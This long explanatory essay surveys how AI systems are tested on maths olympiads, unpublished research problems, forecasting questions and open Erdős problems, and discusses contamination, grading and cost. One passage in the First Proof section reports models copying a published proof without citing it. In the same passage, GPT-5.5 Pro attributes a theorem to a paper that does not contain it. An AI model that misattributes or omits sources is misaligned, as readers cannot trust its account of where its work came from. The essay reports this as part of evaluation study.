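The first AIME problem asked for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 and 97 are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and someone had already asked on Quora when b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 has to divide 56. The only bases above 9 that satisfy this are 21 and 49, so the answer is 70.

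If a model could solve all eight problems only because of the copies, its score would be 27 points too high. The real effect is probably far smaller. Balunovic and colleagues say the copied problems are mostly easy ones that good models would solve anyway. The AIME consists of two 15-problem exams that get harder as they go on, and all eight problems are among the first ten in their exam. But copies could matter more for a weak model, which is less likely to solve those problems without them.

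### Who graded the AI at the olympiad

The IMO has an unusually careful grading system for written proofs. vEnhance (2025), who has worked as a coordinator (the IMO's word for a grader), describes it in *IMO 2024 and 2025*. A marking scheme fixed before the exam covers the usual kinds of partial progress. Each country's leaders then read their own students' work and agree on the marks with the coordinators.

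In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that only 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold medals. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that IMO coordinators graded its solutions by the criteria they used for students, and it quotes the IMO's president confirming the score. Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, thinks the grading went so smoothly that people hardly noticed how unusual it was for an AI test. He recommends the same approach elsewhere, such as by entering AI work for best-paper awards at conferences.

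Some attendees were much less happy with how the solutions were marked. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to mark solutions on the spot. Normal grading also involves the country leaders, a confidential marking scheme and discussion among coordinators to keep the marks consistent. *IMO 2025* (2025), a participant's account, calls any claim of official grading a misrepresentation "at best".

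The scores are probably right. Both companies published their proofs, and Google's 35 points came from five complete solutions. It scored nothing on the sixth problem, so its total included no partial credit, which is where the marking scheme and the discussions matter most. The coordinator's other complaint is harder to answer. There was no formal agreement about how AI companies would take part, and a company could keep quiet about a bad result, whereas a student's score is published even if it is zero. The announced scores therefore show what the best systems could do, but reveal little about how many others tried and failed.

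Comparisons with students are also awkward because a model may write many solutions and submit the best. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* likens this to several students working separately and then handing in one paper. In MathArena's IMO test, GPT-5 wrote 32 proofs for each problem, chose among them itself and scored 16 points, three short of a bronze medal. A judge who looked at some of the models' raw proofs estimated that their scores would probably have been below 10% without this selection.

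The 2025 medals may have revealed little. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that Google's system realised potential that was already visible in models that spring. Models on sale before the olympiad also did fairly well on it.

### Full marks

The procedure was clearer in 2026. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu, one of the entrants, said the rules prohibited human intervention. Xiaohongshu and Huawei announced perfect scores, which only 7 of the 666 human contestants achieved. The investor Deedy Das also tried the problems on four leading models and reported that each scored 42 out of 42.

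Other olympiads are also writing rules for AI models. IOAI (2026), the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, has a separate track for them, in which a jury verifies the entries. A company may enter a model that the public can't use, but that model gets only a percentile and no award.

The MathArena group arranged for the official jury of the December 2025 Putnam to grade six AI submissions. The best system, from DeepSeek, scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three human participants. MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), from the association that runs the contest, reports that 4,335 students competed and that the top score was 110 out of 120. The jury knew that models had written the submissions, which could have raised or lowered their marks. At the Miklós Schweitzer competition a month earlier, the group had submitted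 AI solutions without telling the graders.

The startup Axiom Math (2026) had its system write the Putnam solutions as formal proofs in Lean, so it didn't need a jury. The system proved all 12 problems, but only 8 within the exam time. Formal proofs are slow to write. *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists 110 minutes and 652 lines for the first problem, whereas a student has an average of half an hour per problem.

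Programming contests are easier to grade because the judges run each program on secret inputs. At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. A month earlier, OpenAI reported an IOI score that would have placed it sixth among about 330 contestants. IOI's *IC 2026 Feb Minutes* (2026) mention a plan to discuss a "more proper and formal" AI competition for 2026.

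### Why committees don't write harder papers

A competition's problem committee could probably write harder problems, but they would be worse for its contestants. For example, according to its regulations, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) exists to "discover, encourage and challenge mathematically gifted young people". Contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, which by convention don't require calculus or other university mathematics.

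The exams are already very hard for the contestants. At the 2026 IMO, the median mark was zero out of seven on two of the six problems, and one or two on two others. If the committee made these problems harder, more students would score zero, and the marks would be less useful for telling them apart.

Competition committees could write a separate exam for AI models, but it would lose most of the advantages of using competitions. No students would take it, so there would be no free human baseline, and someone would have to pay for the extra work. First Proof, a set of questions that mathematicians took from their own research, is closer to such an exam than to an olympiad.

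### Uses for a saturated contest

Written proofs can still be useful for testing graders. For the 2026 USAMO, the MathArena group had three models mark the proofs and then reviewed every solution by hand. The table shows the scores each grader awarded.

| Author of the proofs | After human review | GPT-5.4 as grader | Claude Opus 4.6 as grader | Gemini 3.1 Pro as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
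| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

The graders agree on the nearly perfect proofs but not on the flawed ones, to which Gemini gave up to 19 points too many. GPT-5.4 looks excellent, though the human reviewers saw the proofs after the models had marked them, which may have made agreement more likely. A score for correctness alone also misses differences in how the proofs are written. The reviewers found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow, while some open-weight models left out important details or wrote long paragraphs that were hard to read.

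Once several models can solve the problems, they can also be compared on cost. GPT-5 scored 16 points at the 2025 IMO, at a cost of about $54 per run. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-agent company Cline, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on the 2026 problems for $3.23, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff, for 12 cents.

That gold medal is doubtful. Cline took the best score for each problem from several attempts, but the price covers only the best run. Models graded the answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most generous grader in MathArena's comparison, settled their disagreements. Two undeserved points would be enough to turn a silver into a gold. The difference in price is more convincing, since Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much for 11 more points.

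A change of format can also restore some difficulty. MathArena originally left out Kangaroo, a multiple-choice contest for younger pupils, because it was too easy for models. The group later added Kangaroo problems that need visual reasoning and presented each as a single image. GPT-5.5 scored 95% on these, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 72%.

*Beyond Benchmarks* concludes that the short-answer contests are now mainly useful for testing smaller models and for checking whether a new training method works. The IMO is also still hard enough for these uses. Qwen 3.6 35B, the smallest model in Cline's test, scored 16 out of 42 on the 2026 exam, equal to the human median. Cline expects models that run on a phone to solve the 2027 problems.

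## Questions whose answers are not yet public

Competitions produce few new problems, and those stay secret only until the exam. A test-builder can avoid inventing hard questions by using ones that already come up in research or forecasting, before the answers are public. The answer may already exist, as when a mathematician has finished a proof but not yet posted the paper, or it may be due on a known date, like next month's unemployment rate. Either way, the timing keeps the answer out of a model's training data.

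### How First Proof works

First Proof is a series of tests that mathematicians build from unpublished research. It began in February 2026, when Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions from their own work with encrypted answers, which they unlocked about a week later (*First Proof*, 2026). Each question had a proof of roughly five pages or less. Most of the questions came from lemmas, the intermediate steps of larger papers.

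Anyone could try the questions, and nobody formally graded the attempts. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the best public models had solved two of the ten questions in the team's own trials. OpenAI and Google then posted about five and six apparently correct proofs, respectively, from their own systems. Google said no human had intervened, but the organisers had no way to verify this.

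The organisers therefore ran the systems themselves for the second batch, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Each contributor submitted a statement of how hard the problem had been and a complete proof of at most eight pages, which an outside expert checked. Contributors also tried their problems on several models for up to 30 minutes, using a service that stored none of the data. Two candidate problems dropped out because a published result led quickly to the answer. The models solved none of the ten problems that made it into the test.

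Four AI systems then had 24 hours to solve the ten problems without human help. The organisers labelled the solutions with animal names so that the referees wouldn't know which system had written each one. Thirty experts took part in the grading, most of which happened at a two-day meeting at Harvard, and two or three of them graded each solution. They rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The top two ratings counted as a pass. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust another specialist to fix it and wouldn't need to check the fix.

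| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Systems formally tested | None | 4 | 5 |
| Grading | Informal discussion | 30 referees | 30 referees |
| Best score out of 10 | About 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Cost of the best score | Unknown | $3,186 | $1,888 |

ProofCouncil, a harness from an academic team, had the best score in both June and October. In June it mainly called GPT-5.5 Pro, which solved five problems on its own for $117. By October it used GPT-6 Astra, among other models. First Proof (2026) reports that Astra alone solved seven problems for $36, so ProofCouncil's two extra problems cost about $926 each. With only ten problems, a lead of two could easily be luck, but in June ProofCouncil did at least as well as OpenAI's model on every problem it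 answered.

(First Proof puts ProofCouncil's gain since June at two problems, not three. It presumably credits the harness with a June problem that it lost to errors on OpenAI's servers.)

The October test also included a harness running on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. It cost about $2,000 and solved none of the problems. Since each batch has new problems, the rise in scores isn't an exact measure of progress, though the higher page limit suggests that the October problems were no easier.

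### What the referees found

How long a problem had taken people was a poor guide to how hard it would be for the AI systems. One June problem, in lattice theory, had taken its two contributors four to five months, and two systems solved it essentially flawlessly. The contributors of another, on matroids, thought an advanced graduate student could solve it, but none of the four systems passed.

Some questions also had no single answer. One was to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds. The contributors could prove it only for probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil did not find their argument, but it proved the inequality for other values, such as 1/3 and 1/4, and showed that it fails for most values above 1/3. The referees judged part of this to be new and passed the response. A program could not sensibly have marked it by comparing it with an answer key.

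Citations were a serious weakness in June. Richard Schwartz contributed a problem about Möbius bands, and three systems solved it by adapting a proof he had already published for a similar problem. Two of them didn't cite his paper, and one of those two followed it line by line in places. On another problem, GPT-5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed the theorem to a paper that doesn't contain it.

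Missing citations make the test less informative, because readers cannot tell whether a system came up with an idea or looked it up. In June, referees could not fail a solution for missing citations, since they had to pass any correct and comprehensible proof. In October, they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. The writing was generally weak too, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

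### Why a wrong proof now loses points

The October test also introduced negative scores. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a scale from −1 to 1, on which 0.5 or more counts as correct and a withheld answer gets zero.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and no answer scores 0. If a system has probability p of being right, answering scores 2p − 1 on average, so it should answer only when p is above one half. In June, a system lost nothing by submitting a bad proof, and 22 of the 39 solutions failed after two or three experts read each one.

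Siege, Anthropic's entry, withheld five answers and got three of the other five right. MerLean, an academic harness, apparently answered all ten and got four right. If each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, Siege would score +1 and MerLean −2, even though MerLean solved more problems. The headline count of correct solutions gives no credit for withholding an answer, so developers who care mostly about headlines still have a reason to let their systems guess.

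### A batch works only once

After the results come out, anyone can read the problems and solutions. *Continual Graph Memory* reports that a harness called Ansatz solved nine of the ten June problems in full in September 2026. Ansatz had no web access, but the solutions had been online for three months and may have been in the training data. A model also did the grading, mostly by comparing conclusions. Ansatz's score of nine therefore can't be compared with ProofCouncil's six.

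New batches will be hard to produce quickly. Abouzaid and colleagues estimated in February that a typical mathematician might create and solve only a few suitable questions a year. Grading is also laborious. At the $100 an hour that GPQA paid, thirty referees working two eight-hour days would cost $48,000, or $4,800 per problem, and the next batch would need the same work. First Proof's referees receive only modest research funding. Lauren Williams, one of its organisers, calls grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

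Old batches can still help test automatic graders. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reuses the June referee reports because they record what each error was and where it occurred. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses 94 First Proof solutions, 59 of them invalid. If such graders become reliable, First Proof will need fewer referees. The graders can't simply be the models that wrote the proofs. In one version of Ansatz, models reviewed their own intermediate results and rejected 3 of 831. A fresh model then rechecked 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20.

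The problems may also have to get harder, because at least one system solved each of the ten in October. First Proof could ask for longer proofs, but those take longer to referee. First Proof plans its next batch for January 2027.

### Unpublished experiments

Researchers in other fields also have unpublished results. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on Americans, with 476 measured effects. In a simple experiment of this kind, some participants read a message and others don't, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' answers. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate the participants' answers and compared the predicted effects with the real ones.

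GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For studies that were still unpublished, and so could not have been in its training data, the correlation was 0.90. If the model had relied on memory, it should have done worse on these.

A high correlation doesn't mean the predicted sizes are right, though. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is double the true effect. The measured effects also vary by chance because each experiment samples a limited number of people, so even a model that predicted every true effect exactly would miss some of the measured ones.

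### How a forecasting test works

Forecasting tests use questions that nobody can answer yet. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and generates others from databases of share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. Epoch AI describes a system that collects new questions and results every night and regularly samples new rounds. A forecaster gives a probability for each event, then waits for the outcome.

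The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a model gives an 80% chance of an interest-rate cut and the cut happens, the model scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If there is no cut, it scores 0.8², or 0.64. The test averages these scores over all the questions, and lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

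The Brier score rewards honesty about uncertainty. Suppose the chance of a cut is 80%. A forecaster who says 80% will average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16, compared with 0.20 for saying 100% and 0.25 for saying 50%.

Even a forecaster who knows the exact chance can't average below 0.16 on such questions, or below 0.25 on fair coin tosses. The best possible score on a forecasting test is therefore above zero, but nobody knows by how much, so it is hard to judge how much room is left for improvement.

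Scores also depend on which questions a forecaster gets. Someone who gets only questions with near-certain outcomes will have an excellent Brier score without much skill. ForecastBench tries to correct for this by adjusting scores for question difficulty.

### Models against superforecasters

ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). By July 2026, the institute had concluded that the best systems had probably caught up.

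The evidence that AI models forecast as accurately as superforecasters is suggestive but not strong. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives p-values of 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI and about 0.15 for two from xAI, so the test found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between these systems and the superforecasters. A real difference could still exist, because noisy scores make one hard to detect. The institute warns that the results may shift as more questions resolve.

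Good Judgment, a superforecasting company, disputes the comparison. It has an obvious interest in doing so, but some of its objections are good. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the models now face entirely different questions. The comparison therefore depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should help.

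Early leads can also disappear. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters' median on the preliminary leaderboard, but only one still did in April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examines another weakness of the market questions. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, so a model can do well by copying it, which takes no judgment. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had done worse than the price. None had beaten it by more than luck could explain, given so many entries. The two that came closest were a Cassi AI system and the superforecasters' median. The price is a harder standard than the human baseline.

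In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* still put the very best professionals slightly ahead of AI and predicted that the gap would close in about six months. Overall, the best systems are probably close to the typical superforecaster of 2024, but nobody has shown that they are better than the market.

### Waiting for the answers

Separating skill from luck takes many questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a perfect forecaster loses to one with substantial random errors in 24% of 50-question tournaments. The questions also have to resolve before anyone can score the answers, and a model that forecasts inflation a year ahead may be obsolete by then.

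Test-builders can avoid the wait by asking about past events that occurred after a model's training data ends, but a model with web access may find the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one such test, in which a system scored 0.108 and superforecasters scored 0.111 (lower is better). The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. Even that small share could matter, because a single leaked result can reveal the answer to a question and the system led by only 0.003.

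The other way to get results quickly is to ask short-term questions. Many of these are about weather, sport or share prices, and some superforecasters told Good Judgment that AI does well on such topics because it has better access to data, not better judgment. Test-builders who want to measure judgment about slower events, such as wars or elections, will often have to wait months for the answers.

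## Problems that nobody has solved

An open problem is a question that, as far as experts know, nobody has answered. It can still be a test question if a verifier or a group of experts can mark the responses.

People call a problem "open" when they don't know of a solution, though, and it may still be easy. Some open problems have defeated everyone who worked on them, so a model that solves one has done something no person had managed. Others are open only because nobody has tried hard, and a competent specialist might have solved them in a week. Still others were solved long ago in a paper that nobody connected with the question. A model that finds such a paper shows broad knowledge of the literature but has not discovered anything.

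### 700 Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, started a website in 2023 to collect the problems that Paul Erdős posed. In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematical research, on the 700 problems that the site then marked as open. That label roughly meant only that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and not found one.

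Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that Aletheia's checking step kept 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians could not classify 12 of them, often because the question was too open-ended, and sorted the other 200 as follows.

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not mean to ask | 50 |
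| Correct, with a solution already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |

Nine of the 13 useful answers were to problems with existing solutions that people had overlooked. Aletheia found the published solutions to five of them and worked out answers to the other four, which people later discovered had already been published. One of those four was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled another, apparently without its authors noticing that they had answered a question from Erdős.

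Feng and colleagues conclude that the remaining four problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The team's experts thought that none of the solutions would make a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of student exercises.

That conclusion covers only the problems Aletheia solved. A model tends to solve the easy problems first, so the 13 are weak evidence about the other 687. The list also contained the unit distance conjecture of 1946, which many mathematicians had worked on. When an OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026, Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the proof to a leading journal without hesitation.

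Finding out whether a problem had already been solved before a model solved it can take longer than checking the model's proof. The Aletheia team at one point counted nine new solutions, but reduced the count to four as they and outside experts searched the literature. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced that a model had solved problem 333. A few hours later, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977.

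### Choosing from three million unanswered questions

One way to build a test from open problems is to filter a huge number of questions. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with about three million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Simple rules then cut these to the 33,916 that were at least two years old, had no answers at all, and had enough views and votes for their site.

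Next, GPT-4o attempted each question, and a second model judged the attempt. A question stayed in the set if it seemed clear, answerable and objective, if GPT-4o's answer was at most 40% likely to be right, and if experts seemed at most 70% likely to solve it. This left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers chose 500. The topics range from mathematics to mythology.

The rules about views and votes are meant to exclude neglected questions, but a thousand people can read a question without anyone trying to answer it. Some of the science-fiction questions ask for the title of a book that the asker only partly remembers, which the book's author could presumably give at once. A model that names the book has done a useful search, but that is a different achievement from proving a theorem.

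UQ has no answer key, so models do the first round of marking. They check each answer several times, and the software combines their verdicts. The purpose is to discard wrong answers before people look at the rest. Nie and colleagues justify this with an experiment on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, in which stronger models improved faster at judging answers than at producing them. (The many faulty answer keys in that exam make the measurement less precise.)

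The best model passed this screen on 75 of the 500 questions (15%), but an answer can pass without being correct. When the paper came out, people had only begun checking those answers and had confirmed that some were correct.

### Problems that a program can check

FrontierMath: Open Problems instead collects unsolved problems that mathematicians know from their own research. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, known as M₂₃. Mathematicians believe that such a polynomial exists, but no known search method will find one. A computer can quickly check any proposed answer. Other problems require a method that works for every whole number. The verifier can't test every number, so it tries the method on large cases that nobody has solved.

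The test guards more directly than UQ does against problems that are unsolved only because few people have tried them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) presents it as a stable reference point for judging how common AI breakthroughs are among problems that matter. Even the lowest of its four grades of importance requires a problem to be at least ten years old and to have been worked on by at least two independent teams. A solution to a problem in the top grade would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

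A pilot version had 14 problems, all unsolved at its release. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could solve easier variants with known answers, but sometimes recognised the real problems as open and gave up. Barreto and Price had seen the same behaviour in GPT-5.2, and got around it with prompts that made a problem seem easier than it was. A model may therefore fail on an open problem partly because it has learned that the problem is known to be unsolved.

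The full version came out in July 2026 with 50 problems, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. Epoch AI runs each leading model four times per problem. When a verifier accepts an answer, a mathematician must confirm it before Epoch AI adds it to the main count. In the month of the launch, Epoch AI withdrew two problems because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions.

### Sixty-eight problems in Lean

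Requiring a checkable object excludes most of mathematics, where the goal is usually to prove a general statement. FrontierMath Erdős accepts any problem that someone can state in Lean. Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He chose those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and included only problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

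A model has $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each conjecture. It has no internet access, but can use an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, for $218 and $247, while the four other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings, Astra solved three more. The compute for all the attempts cost over $220,000.

One of the three was problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. One such set is 1, 2, 4 and 8. Another is 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best construction before Astra's, the largest number was about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction,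 however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The solution cost $405, so it doesn't count towards the model's score.

| | UQ | FrontierMath: Open Problems | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Unanswered Stack Exchange questions | Proposals from mathematicians | Bloom's collection |
| Items | 500 | 50 | 68 |
| First check | Several models | A separate program for each problem | Lean |
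| Reported results | Best model passed the screen on 15% | None of the 14 pilot problems solved at release | 3% for GPT-6 Astra at launch; 17 solved by anyone by 29 October 2026 |

The 17 problems include the five that Astra solved for Epoch AI. The running list on the page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark counts solutions by people as well as AI, so it measures how much of the test remains unsolved, not how good any one model is.

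### Why announced successes are weak evidence

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao argued that most evidence about AI and open problems comes from uncontrolled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom list four criticisms from the lecture:

- Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
- They often don't disclose the number of attempts or the cost.
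- Mathematicians may have guided the model, and without the prompts nobody can tell how much.
- Part of the solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the training data.

Failures can go unreported. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August 2026, it gave no figure for the problems on which it had spent money without finding a solution (Willison, 2026).

Suppose one company tries 1,000 problems and solves ten, while another tries 20 and also solves ten. If both announce only their solutions, they look equally good, although the first solved 1% of the problems it tried and the second solved 50%. If both had to use the same fixed list of problems, their results would be out of the same total.

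FrontierMath Erdős also fixes the budget and publishes the harness, which addresses the complaint about costs. No person guides the model during an attempt. Different models also face the same problems under the same conditions, a benefit that Adamczewski and Bloom add to Tao's list. At $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs roughly $10,000, which nobody could work out from the successes alone.

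A fixed list does less to prevent contamination. Adamczewski and Bloom address this by using open problems, which have no known full solution to memorise. An overlooked solution is much less likely here than it was with Aletheia, because most of Bloom's 68 problems have had decades of attention. A model may still succeed by combining known techniques, and experts can take a long time to decide how much of a proof is new.

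The list is also public, so a company could spend millions of dollars solving one of the problems privately and train its next model on the proof. That model could then solve the problem within the $300 budget. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the official run can't rule it out.

### OpenAI's 372 results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. The release is far more impressive evidence of what AI can do than Astra's 3%, but it is harder to treat as a test.

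OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That partly answers the complaint about unreported failures, but the success rate depends on what counts as a success. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 problems were fully solved, and that 42% had a complete Lean proof four days after the release. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

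| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 6% |
| A complete Lean proof by 10 October | About 156 | 4% |

These rates can't be compared with Astra's 3%, because the problems differ. Solving 9% of the 4,000 would be unremarkable if most were as obscure as the ones Aletheia solved, but extraordinary if they were as hard as Bloom's 68. Leech and colleagues note that the solved problems include 90 from a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, so they were not all obscure, although AI systems had compiled that list.

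The cost is also only partly clear. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, but this covers only the successes. If the failures took as long, the whole effort used about 12,000 hours, or 32 per published result. Leech and colleagues guess that three hours cost between $100 and $1,000, so each published result would have cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000, including failures. The upper end is close to the $10,000 on FrontierMath Erdős. Some results evidently took much more, since the one on the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure.

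OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't judge how much people helped with the others. It will also take time to find out how many of the solutions were already in the literature. The Aletheia team took a long time to check 13 useful answers, and there are now 372.

Bloom's list provides some independent evidence in OpenAI's favour. He chose his problems before OpenAI's release, which included solutions to many of the 17 that are no longer open. He estimated at the time that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of that quality. So the model solved problems that an expert had already identified as important, not only ones that looked important afterwards. OpenAI's own count of 372 could not have established this.

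### What a failure means

Some of the problems that every model fails may be impossible. If no polynomial has the M₂₃ symmetries, for example, the problem of finding one has no correct answer. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10%, and probably less than 40%, of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems are unsolvable in the required form. If so, every model will score zero on 5 to 20 of the 50 problems, however good it becomes.

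FrontierMath Erdős mostly avoids impossible problems because a disproof counts as a solution. The only impossible ones are conjectures that can't be proved or disproved from Lean's axioms.

Even when a problem is solvable, nobody really knows how hard it is until someone solves it. For the pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems, contributors guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need to have a 50% chance of solving each problem. Their answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and they warned that the guesses might be no better than noise.

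Problem 74, one of the two that Astra solved within the budget, shows how wrong expectations can be. It concerns networks that are nearly two-colourable, meaning that after removing a few links from any finite part, two colours are enough to give linked points different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however few links had to be removed. Astra proved, with an elementary argument, that three colours always suffice if the number of links to remove grows slowly enough with the size of the part. It found a disproof in all six attempts, once for only $47, although Bloom had listed the problem among the hardest and most interesting and nothing about it had suggested that it would be so cheap to solve.

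The score can also give one discovery too much weight. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the test includes a separate conjecture for each. A proof of any one would settle all three, so a model that found it could gain over four percentage points, more than Astra's total score at launch.

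### Whether Lean checks the right question

Of Aletheia's 63 correct answers, 50 answered an unintended question, and a proof in Lean would not have revealed that. Usually the model had misread a technical term that has several accepted meanings. The original source can also be wrong, as in problem 75, which Bloom's site copied accurately from a paper in which Erdős had misstated the question.

Problem 741 uses the word "density", which mathematicians define in several ways. An agent from Google DeepMind disproved the statement for one definition and proved it for another, and the question is still open for a third. Anyone writing a program to mark the problem as solved or unsolved has to choose one definition beforehand.

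Bloom personally reviewed the AI-written statements for FrontierMath Erdős, and few people know the problems better. Reviewing OpenAI's release is a much larger job. Four days after it came out, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

Requiring proofs in Lean also adds difficulty that has little to do with finding them. The solution to the unit distance problem was 18 pages long, but the formal version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. A model could find a correct argument and then spend the rest of its $300 trying to formalise it. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability. First Proof avoids the need to formalise by having experts read ordinary proofs.

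### Outside mathematics

Software security is one of the few other fields with plenty of unsolved problems and a quick way to check answers. Nobody knows where a program's undiscovered flaws are, but running an attack that exploits one shows whether it works. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026, with data to August) shows how fast models can use up such problems. Published flaws in cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026, and at least 15 of the 36 had some link to AI. The paper also finds that the less serious flaws have generally increased the most, so a simple count would exaggerate progress.

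Computers can also check new records for speed or size, which are a separate kind of test. But in most of science and all of history, somebody has to run an experiment or weigh the evidence to check an answer. UQ covers such subjects only by having models screen the answers before people make the final check. An open question in biology may be just as good a test of ability as one in number theory, but grading a hundred answers to it could take years of laboratory work.

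### How many are left

Most test questions can be reused on the next model, but an open problem stops being open once someone publishes a solution. Epoch AI therefore retires solved problems from FrontierMath: Open Problems and doesn't give models percentage scores. If one model solves a problem in March, a better model released in April can't be tested on it.

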